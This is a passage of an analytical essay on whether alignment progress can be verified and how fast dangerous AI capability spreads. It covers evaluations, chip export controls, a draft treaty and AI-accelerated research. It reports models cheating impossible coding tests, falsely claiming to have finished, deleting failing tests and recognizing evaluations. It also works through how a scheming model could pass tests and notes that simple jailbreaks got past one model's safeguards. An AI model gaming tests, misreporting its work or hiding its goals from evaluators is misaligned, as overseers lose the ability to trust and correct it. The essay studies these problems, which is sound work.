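In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on automated audits of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. This is impressive for 2,400 training examples, but the audits measured only those ten failures.

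Two of the limits the researchers describe correspond to causes of bad judgement that a benchmark cannot fix. First, an unknown failure has no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Second, some failures may appear only when an AI agent works for days, whereas each attempt in the main study needed only about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Alignment could then improve more slowly than general ability because its feedback takes longer to arrive.

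### Does the field change course when results are bad?

Feedback is useful only if people act on it. Anthropic's interpretability team did so in December 2026, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*. Its original goal of fully explaining neural networks had proved difficult, while translating their internal activity into text had gone better, so the team shifted towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by another group, had made a similar case for choosing problems by their importance for AGI and by what the group was well placed to do.

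Someone who agrees with #38 could describe the same decision as a retreat to problems the team can succeed on. The 18-month limit does favour problems found in current or imminent models. But people who use a monitor every day can count what it misses, whereas it was never clear how complete an explanation of a network had to be. The change is good evidence that a team can recognize a disappointing result and respond to it, but weaker evidence that the new direction leads to a solution for superintelligence, since nothing the team measures over 18 months can confirm that.

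### Where the feedback runs out

Anthropic's reports on its own models show how much the present evidence can establish. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and their risks, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found the report inadequate for ruling out misalignment. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

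METR and Anthropic therefore agreed about the risk but disagreed about how much anyone knew about the models' goals. One would expect this if feedback on capabilities is much better than feedback on alignment. Evaluators can test whether a model is able to do something dangerous by giving it a similar task, although it might deliberately underperform. To find out whether it would actually do the dangerous thing, they would have to give it a real opportunity. Evidence that models are too weak to be dangerous also stops being reassuring as they improve.

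Anthropic supports its claim about unknown misalignment with evidence from earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the models in question, and direct tests of their alignment. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each kind of evidence alone, and "very unlikely" on all four together. Several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason.

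Bowkis and his colleagues consider this one of the hardest parts of judging alignment. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. A harmless model passes each test 80% of the time, a scheming one passes 40% of the time, and this model passes all ten tests it is given. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the model can recognize tests, in which case a scheming model would pass as often as a harmless one. The chance that it is scheming is then about 17% after the ten tests, and passing a hundred more of the same kind would barely lower it.

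The researchers in the example could run every test honestly and competently. Their only mistake would be in how they added up the results, and no single study would reveal it. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its own case that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

### Missing standards

Some disagreements about this evidence have little to do with ground truth. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support it. METR had extensive access to private data for a similar review of the August report, published in November. That *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's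 early warning threshold. People chose the threshold, so they could also have agreed in advance which observations would count as crossing it.

Something similar happened after incidents in which Claude models hacked outside targets. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best explained by a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from this claim. Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Even after the incidents, the developer could still argue about whether they were evidence of misalignment.

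Even ordinary safety scores depend on choices that the field has not standardized. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that, according to the company's November 2026 advice, results can change with the order of the answer options, or when a test uses multiple choice instead of open questions. A model that refuses every question about suicide can score well on a test of refusals while failing people who need help. Developers could fix much of this without understanding superintelligence, by agreeing on methods and checking automated graders against human experts.

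### Why success on weak systems may not carry over

Even if the field fixed its standards and its methods worked on every current model, those methods might fail later, because a more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks. A test is informative when a model cannot distinguish it from real use, because the model behaves the same way in both. Once a model can tell the difference, passing the test may show only that it can identify what the testers want. Anthropic also acknowledges that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

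Christiano thinks the change will be more gradual than Yudkowsky expects. He writes that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a big jump from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training a system as it becomes more capable. Each method then only has to work on a model slightly stronger than the last one. This is a good reply if developers would notice a failure at any step. But if the first failure is a model that conceals its goals, they may mistake it for a success and use that model to help check the next.

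In 2026, two commenters on LessWrong argued over whether training can make a model aim at good work when people can see only whether the work looks good. One pointed out that newer models are less likely than earlier ones to delete failing tests so that their code appears to pass. The other replied that nobody knows what current models really care about, and that developers have no reliable way to choose it. The first commenter accepted both points.

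Developers did reduce one kind of cheating, but it was a kind they could see. Bowkis and his colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can measure these rates because they know the tasks are impossible. They don't know in advance whether a proposed solution to alignment is correct. If they train models on human approval of such proposals, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.

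### How other fields manage without quick results

Mathematicians can work for years without knowing whether an approach will succeed, but they know what success would be. Once someone has a proof, others can check it, increasingly by computer. Part of alignment could work like this if researchers could state the property they wanted precisely enough to prove it. They would still have to judge whether the statement described the real system and captured what people care about, because even a correct proof of the wrong property would not protect anyone.

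Christiano argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development, so he doubts Yudkowsky's claim that people could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment. He is clearly right about proofs, and also about flaws, since someone who finds a flaw can usually show it to others. His argument is much weaker for claims that no flaw exists, such as the claim that a system is safe.

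This difference matters in cryptography. Cryptographers can usually prove a scheme secure only by assuming that some mathematical problem is hard, and nobody has proved this for most of these problems. So they publish designs and let experts attack them for years. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had taken 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

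Two years without a successful attack on HAWK was weaker evidence of security than it seemed, because its strength depended on who had tried. People who test an AI system for hidden goals have the same problem if the system is, or will become, more capable than they are. But cryptography's institutions worked well here. Nobody had deployed HAWK, everyone could check the attack, and HAWK's designers did not argue that the result was irrelevant to real signatures. Alignment researchers could likewise publish a method, pay people to break it, and agree beforehand on what counts as a break. The auditing game is an early version of this.

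The field could not copy all of cryptography's customs. Cryptographers can try the strongest attack they know without endangering anybody, and if a candidate breaks, they lose little more than time. With an AI system that could kill everyone, the last and most informative attack would be the system's own, and the field has to stop short of that test whatever customs it adopts.

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Research that aims to raise a number is the easiest to judge. Ordinary experimental science is harder, but it has established methods and testable predictions. Conceptual research, such as deciding whether an argument about superintelligence is sound, is the hardest, because experts often disagree and no experiment settles the matter. Carlsmith hopes that AI can speed up the experimental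 part of alignment research, and that people can then use the results to learn when to trust AI with the conceptual part.

The 2026 experiments support the first half of this hope. Agents do very well when the aim is to raise a number, and people can catch much of their cheating. The second half remains untested and requires evidence about how models generalize from work that people can check to work they can't, the same gap that Bowkis and his colleagues describe. An error there would also affect every later judgement that relied on it.

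### How much of the complaint is technical?

The reductive thesis is mostly right about the final question, whether a method will work on a system far more capable than its makers. Nobody can currently check that, and a better-run field could not check it directly either. If #38 means only that researchers cannot recognize a solution for superintelligence, it adds little to #13 and #18, and people who already accept those two items should not count it as further evidence. Anyone who rejects them, as Christiano largely does, has less reason to believe #38.

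The thesis fails for the many smaller questions that people can answer now. Researchers could already run experiments on which methods reduce deception in existing models, whether auditors can find a planted goal, and which scores hold up when the test format changes. If they neglected such questions in 2022 because other work was easier to publish, that was an institutional failure like psychology's. The same goes for a company that leaves a threshold vague until its models are close to it. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from finding ideas to designing good evaluations. If so, funders can help by paying for tests as well as methods.

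Better feedback would not supply the rare talent that Yudkowsky describes in #39 and #41, but it is more relevant to #40. If more alignment work comes to resemble weak-to-strong supervision, both AI and people who excelled in fields with quick results should be able to contribute more easily. They would still need someone else to tell them which problems the tests leave out.

The institutional causes also do more harm when there is no ground truth, because a field that can check less of its work depends more on its members' willingness to look for flaws in results that benefit them. Wen and colleagues caught their agents' tricks because they knew the correct answers and had other datasets to try. Without those, the highest score would have looked like the best research, and whoever produced it would have had a strong incentive to believe it was.

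## Does proliferation follow from the technology or from politics?

Better tests and clearer standards take time to develop, and in #4 of his list Yudkowsky doubts that there will be much time. In the copy that MIRI hosts, he forecasts that "5 other actors will have the capability to destroy the world" two years after the leading actor does. He expects that weaker and weaker actors will then be able to do it with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power.

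The technical part of this argument is that the cost of reaching a given capability falls, because chips improve and researchers find algorithms that need less computing. The political part is that nobody stops the actors who can then afford it. That part needs its own support, since people don't build everything they can afford. For example, researchers in Shanghai announced in 2018 that they had cloned macaque monkeys, so a well-funded laboratory could probably try to clone a human being, but many countries ban this and there is no confirmed case.

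### How long a small actor needs to catch up

Suppose that the leader spends $10 billion on a dangerous system and that a smaller actor has $100 million. The smaller actor can build the same system once the cost has fallen a hundredfold. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, then

years to catch up = log(100) ÷ log(r)

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, says design changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning extra computing and data into capability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, dates K2 to July 2025 and K3 to July 2026, which implies algorithmic progress of about 2.5-fold a year. This is one company's claim about its own models, but it is close to an older estimate by Epoch AI's researchers that the computing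 needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell 2.8-fold a year. For chips, the example assumes that a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years.

| What improves | Yearly fall in cost | Catch-up time with 1/10 of the leader's budget | Catch-up time with 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and chips | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
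| Algorithms only (chips frozen) | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| Chips only (research frozen) | 1.4-fold | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| Neither | none | never | never |

Freezing chips here means nobody makes them better or cheaper, though anyone can still buy them. This delays the actor with a hundredth of the budget by only 1.4 years, because algorithms keep improving. Freezing research while chips improve delays that actor by almost ten years. The last row shows the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky mentions in #4 as the one exception to his time limit.

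The table keeps the smaller actor's budget constant. If the budget doubled every year, the actor would need 2.4 years, or 2.9 years if chip designs were frozen, so the freeze would delay it by only about half a year. A ban on selling it more chips would delay it longer, because with a fixed stock of chips it would have to wait for algorithms to improve, which takes 5.0 years however much money it has.

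The price of using AI has fallen at a similar rate. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimates that output as good as GPT-4's cost about $20 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) three years ago and costs about $0.40 now, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. At that rate, the price falls about 3.7-fold each year and a hundredfold in about 3.5 years. But competition can also push down the price of running a model, and the cost of training one may fall at a different rate.

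At the rate in the top row, costs fall about twelvefold in two years. Yudkowsky's forecast would then come true if five other actors had at least 8% of the leader's budget and nobody stopped them. Enough companies probably have that much. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and four large Chinese ones about $102 billion. The average Chinese company in that projection would spend about a sixth as much as the average American one. The "5" in #4 therefore depends on how many rich companies want to compete, rather than on a fact about AI systems.

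### How far behind the followers are

The easiest followers to measure are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each model's score on a common index and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

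Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average gap of four months in general capability in the first months of 2026. On cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that gap for the best open-weight model in October. The UK's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so Raschka's estimate of three months may understate the gap.

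All of these gaps are well under two years. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon each trailed by less than a year in at least one comparison. Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's ranking, also has rivals with closed models, such as OpenAI and Google. If #4 had been a forecast about ordinary AI products, it would have been too cautious.

The figures measure how quickly followers match present systems, but #4 is about the capability to destroy the world, which no system has had yet. The gap could be longer for a lethal system if it needed a computer that only one or two companies could build, or a discovery that the leader managed to keep secret. It could be shorter if someone stole the weights.

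One dangerous skill has already spread in roughly the way Yudkowsky describes. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help, and gave access only to trusted defenders. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a US government centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model on cybersecurity.

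The same case supports an objection to #4. Defenders used the five months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, so the world was somewhat better prepared when GLM-5.3 arrived. Christiano expects something like this on a larger scale. He argues that aligned systems can lower the risk from later unaligned ones by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger, and using up opportunities that an unaligned system would need to grow. If he is right, a capability that could destroy the world when the leader first has it may no longer be enough to do so by the time the fifth follower gets it.

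The defenders' head start had limits, though. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 later produced working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. The objection also depends on the leader's own system being safe to use, which Yudkowsky doubts.

### Why a large lead in computing lasts only months

China's largest AI data centres are much smaller than America's. Epoch AI used satellite images and public sources to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). Epoch AI expects Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. At the rate in the table's top row, an actor with 7% of the leader's computing capacity would be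 about two years behind.

Heffernan reports a more careful estimate for the two countries by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The institute found that an American lead of about sixteenfold in training compute would normally mean a lead of about 13 months in capability. That is shorter than the table implies, presumably because Chinese developers keep adding computing of their own. The actual lead was around 6.5 months, and the institute attributed the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. American officials have accused Chinese companies of doing this against the wishes of the stronger models' owners, and China has rejected the accusation.

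Chinese developers also rent foreign chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the institute's figures, puts the computing power available to China in 2026 at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022). About 1 million of that is in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely.

Decisions by companies and governments greatly shorten the gap. American companies sell access to models that others can learn from, cloud providers rent out chips, and developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai give their weights away. Governments could restrict all of this, though doing so would have drawbacks for them. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, welcomed the decision.

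Publishing weights matters especially for #4, because once one follower releases its model, thousands of others can run it without training their own. The largest models are hard to run at first. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's listed setup for running it uses at least 64 AI chips. That rules out most individuals but not a medium-sized company, and smaller models soon catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier.

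### How much chip controls can do

Advanced chips are a promising target for controls because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it doesn't ship them to China. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that at China's main manufacturer, SMIC, about 26% of 7-nanometre chips work, against 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. Chinese chipmakers are also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

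Export controls have a large effect on supply. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they blame export controls for much of its difficulty in catching up. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

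In November 2026 the United States extended its chip controls to remote access. This addresses a gap, since a company that could not import a chip could still rent one in another country. According to Hart (2026), in *Huawei Ascend 910C Closes Gap With Nvidia H100*, the new rules cover the use of chips in offshore data centres and limit Chinese chip designers to TSMC's older processes of 16 nanometres and above.

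Figures from the Institute for Progress allow a rough estimate of how much the rule could widen the gap. If having a sixteenth of the leader's computing puts a follower 13 months behind, each halving adds about three and a quarter months. Losing all remote access in 2026 would remove about a fifth of China's computing and add a little over a month to the gap. The institute expects remote access to grow to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, out of a Chinese total of 8.8 million, and losing it then would add almost two months. Even losing every American-designed chip, about 65% of the 2027 total, would add only about five months.

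These estimates assume that all computing is equally useful. If the best Chinese developers train mainly on foreign chips and use domestic ones to serve customers, the rule would hurt them much more than the averages suggest. Tighter controls on distillation could also restore some of the missing six months. But the general pattern favours Yudkowsky, because a follower's delay grows with the logarithm of its shortage. Controls that greatly reduce a follower's supply of chips may therefore delay it by only months.

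Governments can also relax export controls. Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls, warned that exporting three million of these chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

A further problem is that current American controls are meant to keep the United States ahead, whereas #4 is about what would happen if every powerful actor held back. Dario Amodei has connected the two aims by arguing that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against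 slowing down. If so, each extra month of lead would leave Chinese developers further behind without giving anyone more time to work on alignment.

### What MIRI's draft treaty would require

In 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to declare it and keep it where inspectors could check its use.

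The numbers are fairly consistent. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in training. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned amount of computation, so inspectors could miss a few small clusters without much danger.

That margin shrinks if algorithms improve. If they become 2.5 times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would achieve as much as a run almost a hundred times larger today. The draft would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and would enforce this through national laws and several kinds of monitoring. The table of catch-up times supports this restriction, because halting research delays the small actor much longer than freezing chips does.

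Research is much harder to police than chips. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts shows up in satellite images, whereas a better training method may begin as a few pages of mathematics. A government that banned such research would also have to decide which ordinary computer science to still allow, and many scientists would object to the secrecy and surveillance. But researchers usually need large experiments to find out whether a new method works on large models, so limits on computing would slow them down even where nobody enforced the ban directly.

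Inspectors would also start with a poor count of the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by each of two independent methods, but puts the uncertainty at a factor of ten, mainly because of smuggling and remote access. The Institute for Progress puts the figure for 2026 at 4.6 million. A treaty that gave inspectors access could reduce this uncertainty, but untracked chips already in private hands would be hard to find.

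### Why nuclear weapons spread slowly

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a dangerous technology that spread less than people feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The fifth country to follow the United States was probably Israel, in the late 1960s. That was more than twenty years after the first bomb, compared with the two years in #4.

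Other countries could have worked out how to design a nuclear bomb. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public information, and in about three years they produced a design that experts considered workable. Getting enough enriched uranium or plutonium was harder, because it takes large, expensive plants that inspectors and spies can often detect. Many countries that could have built these plants decided not to build bombs because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, American security guarantees and pressure on allies.

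Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that only a few very complex factories can make them. The comparison fails in other ways, and most of them make AI harder to control:

- A bomb needs a fairly fixed amount of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one, and better designs can't reduce that a hundredfold. Better algorithms can do this to the computing a system needs within about five years, if the 2.5-fold rate holds.
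- Hardly anyone outside governments needs weapons-grade uranium, whereas businesses all over the world already own AI chips.
- Nobody can copy a bomb over the internet, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing.
- The nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons. In Yudkowsky's scenario the leader is as dangerous as the followers, so an agreement that exempted the leaders would not help.

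The last difference also means that success would have to be more complete. The world has survived nine nuclear powers, partly because each can deter the others, but nobody can deter an AI system that its own builders have lost control of. In one respect, this should make agreement easier, because a government gains security from having a bomb but gains nothing from building a system that will kill its own people. Its leaders would have a reason to cheat only if they thought the system would probably obey them, so agreement depends largely on whether they believe the danger is real.

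### How much cooperation would be enough?

Every row except the last in the table of catch-up times has a catch-up date, which supports Yudkowsky's view that holding back together postpones the time limit without removing it. The delay could still help a lot. The research freeze gives about ten more years, which in the earlier example with invented numbers would raise the researchers' chance of solving alignment from 22% to 38%, provided the freeze didn't restrict alignment research.

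In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano also sees a hard policy problem, and he grants that a policy such as restricting access to powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards. But he thinks such a success is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. He therefore considers it a mistake to prefer a plan in which one laboratory uses a dangerous AGI to impose the policy, unless one knows a great deal about how governments work, and he doubts that Yudkowsky does.

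Of the four people who commented on #4 in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, three answered "unclear" and one mostly disagreed. One of the three thought worldwide cooperation would be very difficult but that Western laboratories could feasibly cooperate, which might be enough to end the period of acute danger or at least buy time. Another thought extreme circumstances can produce extreme political changes, and the third thought people might be able to buy time. The person who mostly disagreed hoped the culture around AI could shift.

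Judging by the 2026 figures, Western cooperation alone would gain little time. If every Western laboratory stopped at the same level, Chinese developers would reach that level in about six months, or in about a year if they could no longer learn from Western models. They might then slow down, since they would have nobody left to copy, but the Western laboratories would depend on China's government to keep them from going further. The respondent thought Western cooperation was most likely to be enough if AGI was close, which is plausible if alignment researchers need only the extra six to twelve months. If they need ten years, the agreement has to include China and probably cover research as well as chips.

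## Where does the time pressure come from, and can it be relieved?

The time limit in #4 comes from followers catching up with the leader, but the deadline arrives sooner if the leader builds a lethal system itself. How soon that could happen depends partly on how fast the technology improves, and partly on competition among the leading developers, which discourages each of them from stopping to check its work. More recently, AI has also begun to speed up its own development. No single company can do much about the general pace of the technology or the competition. Any company could reduce the speedup from AI by keeping its newest model out of its research, though it might then fall behind its rivals.

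### A deadline and a single try

In #4, Yudkowsky says a time limit and a single try would each be a grave challenge alone. People have met each challenge separately, on problems they understood better than advanced AI. COVID-19 vaccine developers were in a hurry, but many teams tried different designs, and one team's failure did not stop the others. The James Webb Space Telescope's engineers had only one try, because nobody could travel out to repair it, but they were able to postpone the launch from 2007 to 2021.

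Yudkowsky argues that alignment researchers lack both time and the ability to retry after a failure. If each attempt to align a lethal system took a year and had a 10% chance of success, researchers who could safely retry would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five years. With only one try, their chance would be 10%, and waiting would raise it only if people used the time to prepare better.

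### How fast AI is improving

METR measures the pace with "time horizons". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that predicts how often a model will succeed at tasks that take people a given time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work unattended.

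*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Progress is less impressive where answers are harder to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

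Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's trend suggests, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some of these data, estimating that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

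If a curve like METR's fits those four percentages, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed half the time rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. This estimate is crude, and researchers may have given them harder work as the agents improved. But it suggests that Naam is right about the task length, which is far below 27 hours, and less clearly right about how fast it grew. Naam's comparison uses an 80% success rate, at which growth was much slower. Agents seem to have become able to complete longer tasks some of the time, but not reliably.

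This matters for the deadline because a company that wants AI to take over its research needs the abilities that improve slowly as well as those that improve quickly. If AI remains poor at choosing which experiments to run, people have to keep choosing them, even if AI can write the code very quickly.

### AI that speeds up AI research

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*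 gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes about 80% of the present speed-up to AI, but calls that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

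A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by working backwards from the doubling. Capability grows through better algorithms and more computing. If each had contributed half of the old growth and only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

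Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling the pace takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies research labour about tenfold. Anthropic's staff estimated twelvefold in informal polls, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

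In the same calculation, a tenfold increase in labour only doubles progress, because experiments still need computing and good ideas become harder to find, so the acceleration might not sustain itself. But the new models can also add labour, and Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and is not confident in that conclusion.

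This loop is dangerous for alignment because each generation of models arrives sooner than the last, which leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it helps build the next one, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Competition alone could make a company rush this check, but the loop would increase the time pressure even if the company had no rivals, unless it chose to wait.

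### How much time is left?

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply after METR's report. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had previously given a median date of about 2030 for AI that could replace the best researchers.

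The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates from a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

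The two milestones are fairly similar, so the groups do actually disagree. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report and most of the autumn's results, and would probably give earlier dates now. But a single report that was missing most of its best evidence moved Lifland's median by about three years. If the next report showed a bottleneck, his forecast might move back just as far.

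In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people have begun to expect superintelligence that year. He sensibly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

Christiano's view has also changed. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argued that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research, so self-improvement would not necessarily lead quickly to a lethal situation. METR's finding suggests that AI has roughly reached this point at Anthropic. But Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano warned that AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. He may still be right that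 AI speeds up both kinds of research, but his call for a pause implies that it has not helped alignment enough.

### Is the pressure chosen?

Many people at the AI companies would prefer to go more slowly. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia head Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

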